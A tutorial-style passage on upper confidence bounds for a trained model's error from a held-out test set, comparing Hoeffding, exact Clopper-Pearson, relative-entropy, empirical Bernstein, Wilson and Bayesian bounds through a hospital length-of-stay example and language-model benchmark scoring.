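# Confidence bounds on a trained model's error from a held-out test set

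## What a test-set bound claims

A test-set bound is an upper limit on a trained model's average error on new cases. To compute it, someone runs the finished model on labelled cases (cases with a known right answer) that were not used to build it, averages the errors, and adds a margin for chance variation in which cases were sampled. The bound has a confidence level, often 95%. The method applies the confidence interval, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman introduced in 1937, to trained models.

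A hospital is testing a model that predicts how many days a patient will stay. Actual stays and predictions both lie between 0 and 30 days. The hospital sets aside 400 patients whose records the developers never used and runs the model on them. The predictions are off by 2.4 days on average, and the standard deviation of these errors is 3.0 days. The hospital wants an upper bound on the average error over future patients, and it accepts a 5% risk that the method produces a bound that is too low.

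The predictor, f, is the trained model, a fixed rule that turns what the hospital knows about a patient, x, into a prediction f(x). The loss is a number that scores one prediction against the actual outcome, y. Here it is the absolute error |y − f(x)|; for predictions that are either right or wrong, it is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Whoever uses the predictions chooses the loss. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2025) gives the example of a fire alarm, where a missed fire costs the owner a house worth 3,000,000 kroner and a false alarm costs 2,000 kroner for a call-out. Counting each as one mistake would badly misrepresent the owner's interests. The range of the loss, B, is the largest value it can take; for the hospital, B = 30.

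The true error, R, is the expected loss of f on a new case from the population. Nobody can observe it, because that would take the whole population. The test error is the average loss over the n cases in the test set, which is 2.4 days for the hospital. Both describe the error of this one fitted model, not the average error over all the models the training algorithm might have produced.

An upper confidence bound is a number computed from the test set that is at least R with probability 1 − δ or more, where δ is the permitted failure probability. Most such bounds have the form

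with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the test set, R ≤ test error + margin.

For the hospital, δ = 0.05. Hoeffding's inequality, one standard method, gives a margin of 1.84 days and so a bound of 4.24 days. This bound is finite-sample, meaning that it holds at n = 400, not only as n grows without limit. It is also distribution-free, meaning that it holds for any pattern of small and large errors, provided the following conditions are met.

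- The range is known: before testing, somebody can name a B that no loss will exceed.
- The test cases are representative and independent: each is a separate random draw from the same population as the future cases.
- The test set is untouched: nobody used it to train f, to tune it, or to choose it over another model.

Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, describes independent draws from the population as the only assumption in his treatment that nobody can verify. It is the only one because right-or-wrong losses always have a range of 1, and a strict protocol can keep the test set locked away until the model is final. With absolute errors, a bounded range is also an assumption, and it is harmless for the hospital only because both stays and predictions are capped at 30 days.

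### Why the model's size drops out

The margin of 1.84 days depends only on n, B and δ, so it would be the same for a formula with five coefficients as for a neural network with five billion parameters. The argument for this is short, though people who have heard that large models overfit often find the result suspicious.

Once training ends, f is a fixed function, so its loss on a randomly drawn test patient is random only because the patient is. If n patients are drawn independently from the same population, their losses are independent, identically distributed (i.i.d.) numbers between 0 and B, with mean R by definition. How far the average of n such numbers is likely to fall below their mean is an old problem in statistics, and its solution does not depend on where the numbers came from. The thesis *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) proves its hold-out bound for neural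 networks this way, first fixing the classifier and then applying Hoeffding's inequality.

Training is also random, since a different training set would have produced a different f with a different R. The guarantee still holds. For every possible training set, the chance that the later test set yields a false bound is at most δ, so the average of these chances over training sets is also at most δ. Because the argument conditions on the training data, it doesn't depend on the training method, however complicated that method was.

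When each prediction is either right or wrong, the number of test errors follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in repeated tosses of a biased coin (Hsu, 2023, *Some uses of the binomial distribution*). This distribution depends only on the number of test cases and the true error rate, not on how many parameters the model has.

The model's size and training method still affect R, and therefore the test error. They can also affect how much the losses vary, which some of the tighter bounds use. But they affect the bound only through the losses, which the tester can see.

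The same reasoning fails if the tester reuses the training cases, because f depends on those cases. Seldin's example is the one-nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the most similar training case. Each training case is its own nearest neighbour, so the rule has zero error on its training set (barring identical cases with different labels), while its true error is usually well above zero. The training errors are therefore not draws from a distribution with mean R, so a margin designed for such draws does not apply to them.

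### What the 95% refers to

In the bound R ≤ test error + margin, R is a constant and the test error is random. Seldin therefore recommends reading the inequality as a statement about the test error: with probability at least 1 − δ, the test error does not fall below R by more than the margin. Another sample of 400 patients might have given a test error of 2.3 or 2.6 days. With a standard deviation of 3.0 days per patient, the average over 400 patients has a standard deviation of about 3.0/√400 = 0.15 days, and the bound varies with that average. At 95% confidence, at least 95% of randomly drawn test sets give a bound at or above R, and this share is called the procedure's coverage.

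Neyman justified the practice by how often it is right in the long run. A statistician who collects the data, computes the limits and asserts that the true value lies between them is performing a random experiment that succeeds with a known probability. In Neyman's account, even if the statistician faces a thousand different estimation problems, each with its own unknown and its own probability law, the assertions will be right at about the rate given by the confidence coefficient. So if a hospital computes a 95% bound for a length-of-stay model this month and another for a readmission model the next, both count towards the same long-run success rate of 95%.

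Once the bound has been computed as 4.24 days, R is either at most 4.24 or it is not, and the 95% is not the probability that it is. Neyman asked whether, with the sample drawn and the limits computed, the true value lies between them with the stated probability, and he answered "obviously in the negative". Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, call the contrary belief the fundamental confidence fallacy and use a deliberately silly procedure to show that it can be completely wrong. The procedure takes two observations of a continuous quantity and reports an interval containing every number if the first is larger, and an empty interval otherwise. This is a valid 50% confidence procedure, yet anyone who sees the result knows for certain whether the interval contains the true value.

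An upper bound can also have 95% coverage and be useless. Suppose a procedure ignores the 400 patients and randomly reports 30 days with probability 0.95 and 0 days otherwise. A report of 30 days is always true but uninformative, because no average error could be larger, and a report of 0 days is false for any model that ever makes an error. To be useful, a bound must also be low when the true error is low, and this is what separates good procedures from bad ones.

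The 5% error rate of a 95% bound is a rate over all test sets, and the rate can be far higher among the test sets that gave low bounds. This matters when people act on low bounds, even if the procedure is a sensible one. Suppose a health agency tests 1,000 models, each on its own fresh test set, and approves those with a 95% upper bound of 4.24 days or less. Suppose also that only 10 of the models have a true error that low, and that all 10 pass. Each of the other 990 may pass with a probability of up to 5%, which would add about 50 approvals. Only about one approved model in six would then have a true error of 4.24 days or less. About 950 of the 1,000 bounds would still be true, consistent with the 95% level, but all the false ones would belong to approved models.

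To say how probable it is that this particular model has a low error, one needs to know how common good models were to begin with. A Bayesian analyst therefore starts with a prior distribution, which assigns probabilities to the possible values of R before the test. The analyst updates it on the test losses to get a credible interval, a range that contains R with, say, 95% probability given the data. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misreadings, notes that this requires further assumptions beyond those behind the confidence interval. For absolute errors, the analyst also has to model how the individual losses are distributed. Neyman objected that the unknowns are usually constants with no prior distribution, and that where a prior does exist, the analyst seldom knows it. A credible interval answers the question most people are asking, but if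 the prior is badly chosen, the stated 95% may not match how often such intervals contain R.

Lee (2026), in *Either a Confidence Interval Covers, or It Doesn't (Or Does It?)*, argues that so strict a ban on after-the-fact probabilities would rule out ordinary medical reasoning. Suppose a flu test is positive for 75% of infected patients and negative for 98% of healthy ones. At a prevalence of 10%, a patient who tests positive has the flu with probability 81%, and doctors use that figure even though she either has the flu or doesn't. In Lee's account, the 95% and the "true or false" come from a single probability model, conditioned on different amounts of information. This seems right for a bound whose value nobody has looked at yet, so 95% is then a reasonable forecast that it holds. Once the value is known, the flu example helps less. The 81% depends on the prevalence, and would fall to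 about 27% at a prevalence of 1%, but a test-set bound comes with no corresponding figure for how common good models are.

### One side or two

The hospital only wants to know how bad the model could be, and a one-sided upper bound assigns the whole 5% chance of failure to that side. A two-sided statement also limits how good the model could be, so it has to split the 5% between two ways of failing. Langford states that if an upper and a lower bound each hold with probability 1 − δ, they both hold with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

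Splitting δ evenly between an upper and a lower limit replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(2/δ) in Hoeffding's margin, B√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). For the hospital, the margin grows from 1.84 to 2.04 days, and R is bounded between 0.36 and 4.44 days. This loss of precision is small, but it brings no benefit if nobody needs the lower limit. It is also easy to incur by accident. The hold-out bound in *Explaining generalization in deep learning* is one-sided but uses ln(2/δ), so it is valid but slightly looser than necessary. Lower limits are useful for comparing models. As Seldin notes, showing that one model beats another requires an upper bound on the first model's error and a lower bound on the second's.

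### The case for reporting the bound

In a 2005 tutorial, Langford argued that researchers should report classifier results using the test-set bound. He wanted it to replace the habit of estimating the variance of the observed error rate from the test set and going two standard deviations either way, as if the error rate were normally distributed. He trained decision trees on a collection of public datasets and compared the two kinds of interval on held-out cases. Some of the two-sigma intervals included impossible error rates, below 0 or above 1. Worse, when a tree made no test errors, the estimated variance was zero and the interval shrank to a point, even though a finite test can't prove a tree perfect. The test-set bound stays between 0 and 1, and it still allows for a positive true error when no errors are observed.

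Langford described the bound as a game between a learner, who wants to show that learning has occurred, and a sceptical verifier. The learner commits to a classifier, the verifier then draws the test examples, and both can evaluate the bound. The verifier does not need to know how the learner found the classifier.

His complaint is strongest when errors are rare. The bell curve is a large-sample approximation, and it causes little inaccuracy for a classifier with a moderate error rate and many test cases. But developers aim to make errors rare, so the approximation is worst for the models people most want to certify. It is also unnecessary when each prediction is either right or wrong, because the binomial distribution gives the exact probability of every possible error count.

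## Exact bounds when each prediction is right or wrong

The hospital can tolerate a forecast that is off by a day or two, but an error of more than 5 days disrupts its bed planning. So before the test, it also decides to count a prediction as wrong if it is off by more than 5 days and right otherwise. The loss is now 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, and the true error R is the share of future patients for whom the model would be wrong. The model is wrong for 20 of the 400 test patients, a test error of 5%. Because the loss is always 0 or 1, the hospital can compute an exact upper bound on R from the binomial distribution.

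### From an error count to a bound

For a fixed predictor, each test patient produces an error with probability R, independently of the others. A particular sequence of j errors and n − j correct predictions therefore has probability R^j (1 − R)^(n−j), and there are C(n, j) such sequences, one for each way of choosing which j patients are the errors. Summing over all counts up to k gives the binomial tail:

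P(k or fewer errors) = Σ C(n, j) R^j (1 − R)^(n−j), summed over j = 0, 1, …, k.

R is unknown, but we can put a candidate rate p in its place and calculate how surprising the test result would be. If the true rate were 6%, the probability of 20 or fewer errors in 400 cases would be about 24%, so 6% is easily compatible with the test. The probability drops to 6.6% for a rate of 7% and 1.3% for a rate of 8%, and it keeps falling as p increases.

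The Clopper–Pearson bound, which C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934, is the largest error rate p at which k or fewer errors have probability at least δ. For 20 errors in 400 cases and δ = 0.05, the bound is 7.2%. Langford calls this calculation binomial tail inversion, because it fixes the tail probability and solves for the error rate.

The bound falls below the true error rate R only when the model makes so few test errors that, at rate R, the probability of that many or fewer is less than δ. Let k* be the highest error count for which this is so. Then the bound is false exactly when the model makes k* or fewer errors, which has probability less than δ by the definition of k*. This holds for every R and every n.

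The Clopper–Pearson bound is also the lowest that keeps the guarantee, among one-sided bounds that never decrease as the number of errors increases. Suppose another such bound is 7.0% after 20 errors. If the true rate were 7.1%, this bound would be too low whenever the test gave 20 errors or fewer. That would happen in more than 5% of test sets, because 7.1% is below the Clopper–Pearson bound for 20 errors. The same argument works for any error count and any value below the Clopper–Pearson bound.

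Software finds the bound through the beta distribution, a family of distributions on the numbers between 0 and 1. To see the connection, give each test case a random number drawn evenly from 0 to 1, and call the case an error if its number is below p. Then k or fewer cases are errors exactly when the (k+1)th smallest number is at least p. The (k+1)th smallest of n such numbers follows a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k, so

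upper bound = the (1 − δ) quantile of Beta(k + 1, n − k), for k < n,

and the bound is 1 if every prediction is wrong. In the Python library SciPy, the hospital's bound is `beta.ppf(0.95, 21, 380)`. SciPy's ready-made "exact" interval is two-sided unless the user asks otherwise. At 95% its upper limit is 7.6%, because it reserves half of the 5% for the lower limit.

### When the test finds no errors

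With no errors the sum has a single term, (1 − p)^n, and the equation (1 − p)^n = δ has the solution

p = 1 − δ^(1/n).

If none of the 400 predictions had been off by more than 5 days, the 95% bound would be 1 − 0.05^(1/400), or 0.75%. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is close to ln(1/δ)/n. At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is 2.996, which gives the rule of three, that after n cases without an error, the true error rate is at most about 3/n. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. Very low error rates need large test sets to certify, and a 95% bound of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without an error.

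### The relative-entropy bound

The exact bound has no closed formula except at the extremes of the error count, and its derivation works only for counts. Langford avoids both limitations by replacing the binomial tail with a larger, simpler expression, which gives a looser bound.

Let K be the number of errors at a candidate rate p, and take any λ > 0. K is at most k exactly when e^(−λK) is at least e^(−λk). Markov's inequality limits how often a non-negative quantity can be large: the probability that it reaches a given level is at most its mean divided by that level. Applying it here, and using independence to multiply the contributions of the n cases, gives

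P(K ≤ k) ≤ e^(λk) (1 − p + p e^(−λ))^n.

This holds for every positive λ, so one may choose the λ that makes the right-hand side smallest. Writing q = k/n for the test error, the best choice for q below p is e^λ = p(1 − q)/(q(1 − p)), and the result is

P(K ≤ k) ≤ e^(−n·KL(q‖p)), where KL(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

KL is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, between two coins with biases q and p. It is zero when q = p and grows as q and p move apart. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives the relative-entropy, or Chernoff, bound, which is the largest p for which KL(q‖p) ≤ ln(1/δ)/n.

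For the hospital, ln(20)/400 is 0.00749, and KL(0.05‖p) reaches that value at p = 8.1%. This bound is higher than the exact 7.2% because the inequality overstates the tail probability. At p = 7.2%, the true probability of 20 or fewer errors is 5%, but the formula gives about 20%. The formula falls to 5% only at p = 8.1%, where the true probability is about 1%. With zero errors, the formula is exact because e^(−n·KL(0‖p)) equals (1 − p)^n.

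Replacing KL(q‖p) with its lower bound, 2(p − q)², turns the relative-entropy bound into Hoeffding's inequality and raises the hospital's bound to 11.1%. This last step causes most of the loosening. The variance of a right-or-wrong loss is R(1 − R), which is 0.0475 at an error rate of 5% and 0.25 at 50%, but Hoeffding's margin is the same for both. The relative-entropy bound is tighter when the error rate is low. The choice matters less in Langford's example of 38 errors in 100 cases, where the variance is near its maximum. The exact 90% interval there runs from 0.30 to 0.47, and the Hoeffding interval from 0.26 to 0.50.

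Anyone with a computer and a count of errors can calculate the exact binomial bound of 7.2%, and has no reason to prefer the relative-entropy bound of 8.1%. The relative-entropy bound is useful mainly because it also holds for losses that take any value between 0 and 1, where there is no binomial count to invert.

### How the normal approximation fails

The normal interval that Langford criticised, also called the Wald interval, estimates the standard deviation of the test error as √(q(1 − q)/n). For a one-sided 95% bound, the hospital would add 1.645 of these standard deviations to 5% and get 6.8%. This is lower than the exact bound, but it doesn't achieve 95% confidence. If the true rate were 6.8%, the normal bound would be too low whenever a test set contained 20 errors or fewer. That would happen in about 9% of test sets, which is more than the 5% risk the hospital accepted.

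Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, showed that a larger test set does not reliably fix the problem. They computed the exact coverage of the two-sided 95% interval for many combinations of n and true rate. At a true rate of 0.5%, coverage climbs to 94.5% at n = 591 and then drops to 79.2% at n = 592. The drop comes from test sets with exactly one error, which occur about 15% of the time. The upper end of their interval is about 2.96/n, which just reaches 0.5% with 591 cases and just misses it with 592, so all of these intervals stop containing the true rate at once. Coverage also jumps at less extreme rates. With 100 cases, it is 95.2% at a true rate of 10.6% and 91.1% at 10.7%.

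Tests of language models often have far fewer than 591 cases. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) used simulations to test how well the usual error bars work at that scale. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation.) They drew 100 true accuracies uniformly from 0 to 1. For each accuracy, they simulated 200 sets of right-or-wrong answers to 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, for a total of 80,000 datasets. They computed several kinds of two-sided interval for each dataset, at confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%, and counted how often the interval contained the true accuracy. They repeated the experiment five times with different random seeds.

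With 100 questions, the nominal 95% normal intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, so they missed it 1.5 times as often as the stated 5%. This is an average over all accuracies, and the miss rate is higher for some. Bootstrap intervals, which are based on how much the average varies when the observed answers are resampled, also fell short. Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to the stated level even with few questions.

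Some of the failures can be seen without simulation. As Langford pointed out, the normal interval has zero width when a model answers every question correctly. The bootstrap interval does too, because every resample is also all correct. Bowyer and colleagues found such intervals in real results from a 20-question test of tool use and a 15-question mathematics competition. The exact upper bound on the error rate for a model with no errors in 20 questions is 13.9%, so a perfect score on such a test is compatible with a true error rate of one in eight. With one to three errors in 20, the 95% normal interval extends above 100% accuracy.

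These simulations drew every question independently. Bowyer and colleagues also simulated questions that come in related groups, but none of the intervals discussed here, including the exact one, is designed for that case.

### Guaranteed coverage or average coverage

Statisticians disagree about what should replace the normal interval, which few of them still defend. The main alternatives to Clopper–Pearson fix the normal interval's worst faults but do not guarantee the confidence level at every error rate.

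The Wilson interval still uses the normal curve, but each candidate error rate p is tested with its own standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)/n). This is positive for every p strictly between 0 and 1, so the interval has a nonzero width even when the model makes no errors on the test set. A Bayesian interval with a uniform prior treats all error rates from 0 to 1 as equally probable before the test. After k errors in n cases, the posterior distribution is Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1), and its quantiles give the limits of the interval.

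One-sided 95% upper bounds for the hospital's 400 patients:

| Method | 20 errors | No errors | At least 95% coverage at every error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson | 7.2% | 0.75% | yes |
| Relative entropy | 8.1% | 0.75% | yes |
| Hoeffding | 11.1% | 6.1% | yes |
| Normal approximation | 6.8% | 0% | no |
| Wilson | 7.1% | 0.67% | no |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 7.2% | 0.74% | no |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or the Bayesian interval and regard Clopper–Pearson as too wide in practice. Brown and colleagues had earlier called it "wastefully conservative" unless the user insists on the stated coverage at every rate. Clopper–Pearson is conservative because an error count is a whole number, so a bound can take only n + 1 different values, and its coverage rises and falls in a sawtooth as the true rate changes. Clopper–Pearson keeps the lowest points of the sawtooth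 at or above the stated level, so its coverage is higher elsewhere. Garthwaite, Moustafa and Elfadaly (2021), in *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, plotted the coverage of one-sided 97.5% bounds with 20 cases and found that it was commonly above 98.5% and sometimes above 99.5%.

Those who prefer the shorter intervals read "95%" as an average over error rates. They accept coverage below 95% at some error rates if higher coverage at others makes up for it, especially when the low coverage occurs at rates nobody expects to encounter. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, notes that many standard statistical methods reach their stated level only approximately or on average, so asking for more here can seem pedantic.

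Defenders of Clopper–Pearson reply that a confidence interval must, by definition, reach its stated level whatever the true value is. Garthwaite and colleagues point out that most of the recommended alternatives do not meet this definition, and that Clopper–Pearson is the shortest on average among the equal-tailed intervals that do. Thulin adds that the binomial distribution is exactly correct for independent right-or-wrong outcomes, so the guarantee holds in practice. In other problems the statistical model is usually only an approximation, so an exact guarantee under the model is worth less.

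The dips can be several percentage points deep. Thulin computed the lowest coverage of nominal 95% intervals over all true rates between 1% and 99%. With 250 cases, it was about 93% for the Wilson interval and about 88% for the Jeffreys interval, a Bayesian interval whose prior favours rates near 0 and 1. With 2,000 cases, the lowest coverage was still no higher than 94% for either interval. The worst dips are usually at true rates close to 0 and 1. Opinion pollsters may safely ignore these, but a model that is nearly always right probably has a true rate in that range.

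The table's Wilson bound for zero errors shows how this affects an upper bound. If the model's true error rate were 0.68%, about 6.5% of test sets would contain no errors, and the Wilson bound of 0.67% would be false for each of them. The uniform-prior bound hardly has this problem. It equals the Clopper–Pearson bound for a test set with one additional correct prediction, so with 400 cases and a low error rate the two are almost the same, and the choice between them depends more on interpretation than on numbers.

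The Clopper–Pearson guarantee requires wider intervals, especially when the test set is small. According to Thulin's formulas, a two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval for n test cases is wider than the Wilson or Jeffreys interval by about 1/n on average, and a one-sided bound is higher than the Jeffreys bound by about 1/(2n). With 400 cases, these differences are 0.25 and 0.125 percentage points. With 20 cases, the two-sided interval is about 5 points wider, which is enough to matter when reading a chart of benchmark scores. The approximate methods also lose their advantage if their intervals are widened enough to guarantee coverage at every true error rate. In one of Thulin's examples, a Jeffreys interval widened this way needed 186 more cases than Clopper–Pearson to reach the same width.

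The simulations by Bowyer and colleagues do not settle the dispute, because their main measure is coverage averaged over evenly spread accuracies, which is the criterion one side prefers. They also drew the accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian interval uses as its prior, so that interval's average coverage is correct by construction. In further simulations, where the true accuracies were mostly high or mostly low, the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the normal ones. This supports using them in place of the normal interval but leaves open whether they should replace the exact one.

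Garthwaite and colleagues propose an intermediate standard, which requires coverage to reach the stated level on average between each pair of neighbouring jumps in the sawtooth. The mid-p method meets this standard at the usual confidence levels, but the Wilson method does not. Mid-p follows the Clopper–Pearson calculation but counts only half the probability of the observed number of errors. For the hospital it gives 7.1%.

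The choice should depend on what the bound is for. Error bars on a table of benchmark scores help readers judge how much the scores might vary, and an interval that is too wide misleads them about as much as one that is too narrow. Wilson or Bayesian intervals suit that purpose, particularly with a few dozen questions. When a decision depends on the bound, as when a hospital will use a model only if its error rate is below 8%, an understated bound is the more serious mistake, and the exact bound's guarantee is worth the extra eighth of a point. Thulin notes that some regulators require exact intervals. *RubricWorld* (2026), a method for revising the marking instructions that language models follow when they grade answers, uses exact one-sided bounds to decide whether to accept a revision. The lower bound on the rate of corrected gradings must be high enough, and the upper bounds on the rates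 of gradings that become wrong must be low enough.

The case for Clopper–Pearson is stronger for one-sided bounds than for two-sided intervals. Some two-sided intervals are shorter and still guarantee coverage because they divide the 5% unevenly between the two ends, though Thulin finds that they have odd properties, such as a 90% interval that is not contained in the 95% one. A one-sided bound can't be tightened this way because the whole 5% is already at one end. Thulin left the one-sided Wilson bound out of his comparison because it performs poorly.

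### An exact bound in benchmark scoring

Many language model benchmarks allow several attempts at each task. The score pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, averaged over tasks. Attempts cost money, so evaluators may run 16 per task and then want to know what the score would be with 32 or 1,000.

Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, use the Clopper–Pearson interval to bound the failure rate without fitting a curve. They treat the tasks as independent draws from a population, and the attempts at any one task as independent with the same chance of success. The number of tasks still unsolved after n attempts is then binomial, so the exact interval, from a to b, covers the population's failure rate after n attempts. For any larger number of attempts k, the failure rate lies between a^(k/n) and b with at least the same confidence.

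Suppose a model fails all 16 attempts on 20 of 100 tasks. The exact 95% interval for the failure rate after 16 attempts is 12.7% to 29.2%. If the model fails all 16 attempts at a task with probability X, it would fail all of 32 attempts with probability X². The average of X² over tasks can't exceed the average of X, so 29.2% is still a valid upper limit for the failure rate after 32 attempts. The average of X² also can't be less than the square of the average of X, so the lower limit is 12.7% squared, or 1.6%.

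The range is wide because the count of unsolved tasks doesn't show whether more attempts could solve most of them or none. Singh and Singh describe the interval as deliberately conservative and show that using the number of successful attempts on each task can narrow it.

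## Bounding the mean absolute error with Hoeffding's inequality and the sample variance

Counting the errors of more than 5 days gives the hospital an exact bound, but the count treats an error of 6 days the same as one of 29. To bound the average size of the errors, the hospital has to use the absolute errors themselves, which averaged 2.4 days over the 400 test patients, with a standard deviation of 3.0 days. It can't get this bound by inverting a binomial distribution, because the distribution of error sizes in the population is unknown. The hospital knows only that the errors are independent draws and that each absolute error lies between 0 and 30 days, but Wassily Hoeffding showed in 1963 that this is enough for a bound.

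### Deriving Hoeffding's bound

An upper bound on the true error R fails when the test error is too far below R. The proof therefore bounds the probability that the test error is at least t days below R, then sets t so that this probability bound equals δ.

Let L be the loss on one test patient and D = R − L that patient's shortfall. Shortfalls average zero over the population, and each lies between R − B and R, an interval of width B. The test error is at least t below R exactly when the shortfalls of the n patients sum to at least nt.

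The next step is the same as for the relative-entropy bound. Applying Markov's inequality to e^(λ·sum), where the sum is the total shortfall of the n patients, and using their independence gives, for any λ > 0,

P(R − test error ≥ t) ≤ e^(−λnt) · (E[e^(λD)])^n,

where E stands for the expected value. For right-or-wrong losses, E[e^(λD)] follows from the error rate alone. Here it depends on the whole unknown distribution of errors, so the proof needs an upper limit that holds for all of them. Hoeffding's lemma supplies one: if D has mean zero and lies in an interval of width B, then

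E[e^(λD)] ≤ e^(λ²B²/8).

To prove the lemma, let ψ(λ) be the logarithm of E[e^(λD)]. At λ = 0, ψ is zero, and its slope is the mean of D, which is also zero. Its second derivative at any λ is the variance that D would have if each of its values were reweighted in proportion to e^(λD). The reweighted distribution still lies on an interval of width B, so its variance is at most B²/4, because the variance is never more than the average squared distance from the interval's midpoint and no value is further than B/2 from the midpoint. Since ψ starts at zero with zero slope and its second derivative never exceeds B²/4, ψ(λ) is at most λ²B²/8.

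With the lemma, the probability is at most e^(nλ²B²/8 − λnt) for every positive λ. The exponent is a quadratic in λ and is lowest at λ = 4t/B², which gives

P(R − test error ≥ t) ≤ e^(−2nt²/B²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for t gives Hoeffding's bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R ≤ test error + B·√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

For the hospital, the margin is 30 × √(2.996/800) = 1.84 days and the bound is 4.24 days. Four times as many patients would halve the margin. The margin is also proportional to B, so a hospital that could only guarantee errors below 90 days would have a margin of 5.5 days from the same test results. The formula gives no bound if B is unknown.

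### What the worst-case variance costs

Most of the 1.84 days comes from the variance limit B²/4. With a range of 30 days, the limit is 225, or a standard deviation of 15 days. Errors vary that much only if the model is exactly right for half the patients and off by 30 days for the other half. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means*, interpret Hoeffding's interval as assuming this worst-case variance. The hospital's test errors had a variance of 9, one twenty-fifth of the limit.

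Some of this waste is avoidable without estimating the variance. The standard deviation can be 15 days only if the mean error is also 15 days, and the hospital's mean error is evidently much lower. A loss between 0 and B with mean R has a variance of at most R(B − R). At a mean of 2.4 days, the variance is at most 66, so the standard deviation is at most 8.1 days. In *Tighter Confidence Intervals for Rating Systems*, Nowak and Tánczos (2019) explain that the relative-entropy bound in effect uses this smaller limit.

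The relative-entropy bound applies to absolute errors because an exponential curve lies below the straight line joining any two of its points. Replacing every patient's error with an error of either 0 or 30 days, while keeping the same mean, therefore can't lower the expected exponential, and errors with only two possible values are the binomial case again. The hospital divides its test error by 30 to get 0.08, then finds the largest p with KL(0.08‖p) ≤ ln(20)/400, which is 0.117, or 3.52 days. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2022) point out in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* that Hoeffding derived this kind of sharper inequality in the same 1963 paper, although the looser one is usually named after him.

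### The empirical Bernstein bound

If the hospital somehow knew that the true standard deviation σ was 3.0 days, it could use Bennett's inequality, whose margin is

σ·√(2 ln(1/δ)/n) + B·ln(1/δ)/(3n).

This comes to only 0.44 days. But the hospital has just the sample standard deviation, s, which varies from one test set to the next like everything else computed from the test. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, proved a bound that uses s and allows for its being too low. With probability at least 1 − δ,

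R ≤ test error + s·√(2 ln(2/δ)/n) + 7B·ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)).

Bounds of this type are called empirical Bernstein bounds. Maurer and Pontil state theirs for losses between 0 and 1, and *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) writes the last term with a general range B, as here. The sample variance s² has n − 1 in the denominator.

The variance term of the margin, which contains s, is proportional to the standard deviation and shrinks as 1/√n, like the margin of an ordinary confidence interval. The range term, which contains B, shrinks faster, as 1/n. For the hospital, ln(2/δ) is 3.689, the variance term is 0.407 days and the range term is 0.647 days. The margin is therefore 1.05 days and the bound is 3.45 days, compared with 4.24 days from Hoeffding's inequality.

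The constants 2 and 7/3 come from combining two statements, each with a failure probability of δ/2. Maurer and Pontil first show that the true standard deviation is at most

s + B·√(2 ln(2/δ)/(n − 1)).

For the hospital, this upper limit is 3.0 + 4.1 = 7.1 days. Substituting the limit for σ in Bennett's inequality gives the margin. The amount added to s contributes about 2B·ln(2/δ)/n, and Bennett's own last term contributes a further third of B·ln(2/δ)/n. These add up to the 7/3 in the range term. So six-sevenths of the range term comes from not knowing the standard deviation, and for the hospital this part adds more to the margin than the variability it observed.

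### When the sample variance does not help

The range term makes the empirical Bernstein bound weak in small tests. The table gives the margins in days for a test error of 2.4 days and a standard deviation of 3.0 days, at 95% confidence:

| Test patients | Hoeffding | Relative entropy | Empirical Bernstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.19 | 3.78 | 6.42 |
| 400 | 1.84 | 1.12 | 1.05 |
| 4,000 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
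| 40,000 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

With fewer than 84 patients, Hoeffding's inequality would give the hospital a tighter bound than the empirical Bernstein bound, and with fewer than about 300, so would relative entropy. With 9 patients or fewer, the range term in the empirical Bernstein bound is more than 30 days by itself, so the bound is vacuous whatever the errors were. Nowak and Tánczos found the same pattern when they simulated five-star ratings of cartoon captions from the distribution of ratings in a real contest. The empirical Bernstein bound needed about four times as many ratings as a sharper method of their own to reach a wide interval, for which small samples suffice. The relative-entropy bound needed almost three times as many as their method to reach a narrow interval.

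Empirical Bernstein also gives a wider margin than Hoeffding's when the errors vary a lot. With 400 patients, this happens once the sample standard deviation exceeds about 8.8 days. More patients raise that threshold, but only to 45% of the range, or 13.5 days. Beyond this point, the variance term alone exceeds Hoeffding's margin, because it contains ln(2/δ) instead of ln(1/δ). (For two-sided 95% intervals, Shekhar and Ramdas put the threshold at 45.8%.) Few models that predict a quantity have errors nearly that variable. Right-or-wrong losses are that variable when the error rate is between about 28% and 72%, but the exact binomial bound is available for those.

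The hospital should choose one of these bounds before it sees the test results. If it computes two 95% bounds and reports the lower one, the reported bound fails if either bound fails, so the guarantee drops to 90%. Computing both at 97.5% restores the 95% guarantee but raises each bound. For the relative-entropy and empirical Bernstein bounds, the lower of the two is then 3.61 days, which is higher than either bound alone at 95% (3.52 and 3.45 days). The hospital can usually choose in advance based on the number of test patients and the errors seen during development.

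### The normal approximation

Most people who put error bars on a mean absolute error add 1.645 standard errors to the test error instead of using any of these inequalities. For the hospital, this gives 2.4 + 1.645 × 3.0/√400 = 2.65 days. The margin of 0.25 days is less than a quarter of the empirical Bernstein margin.

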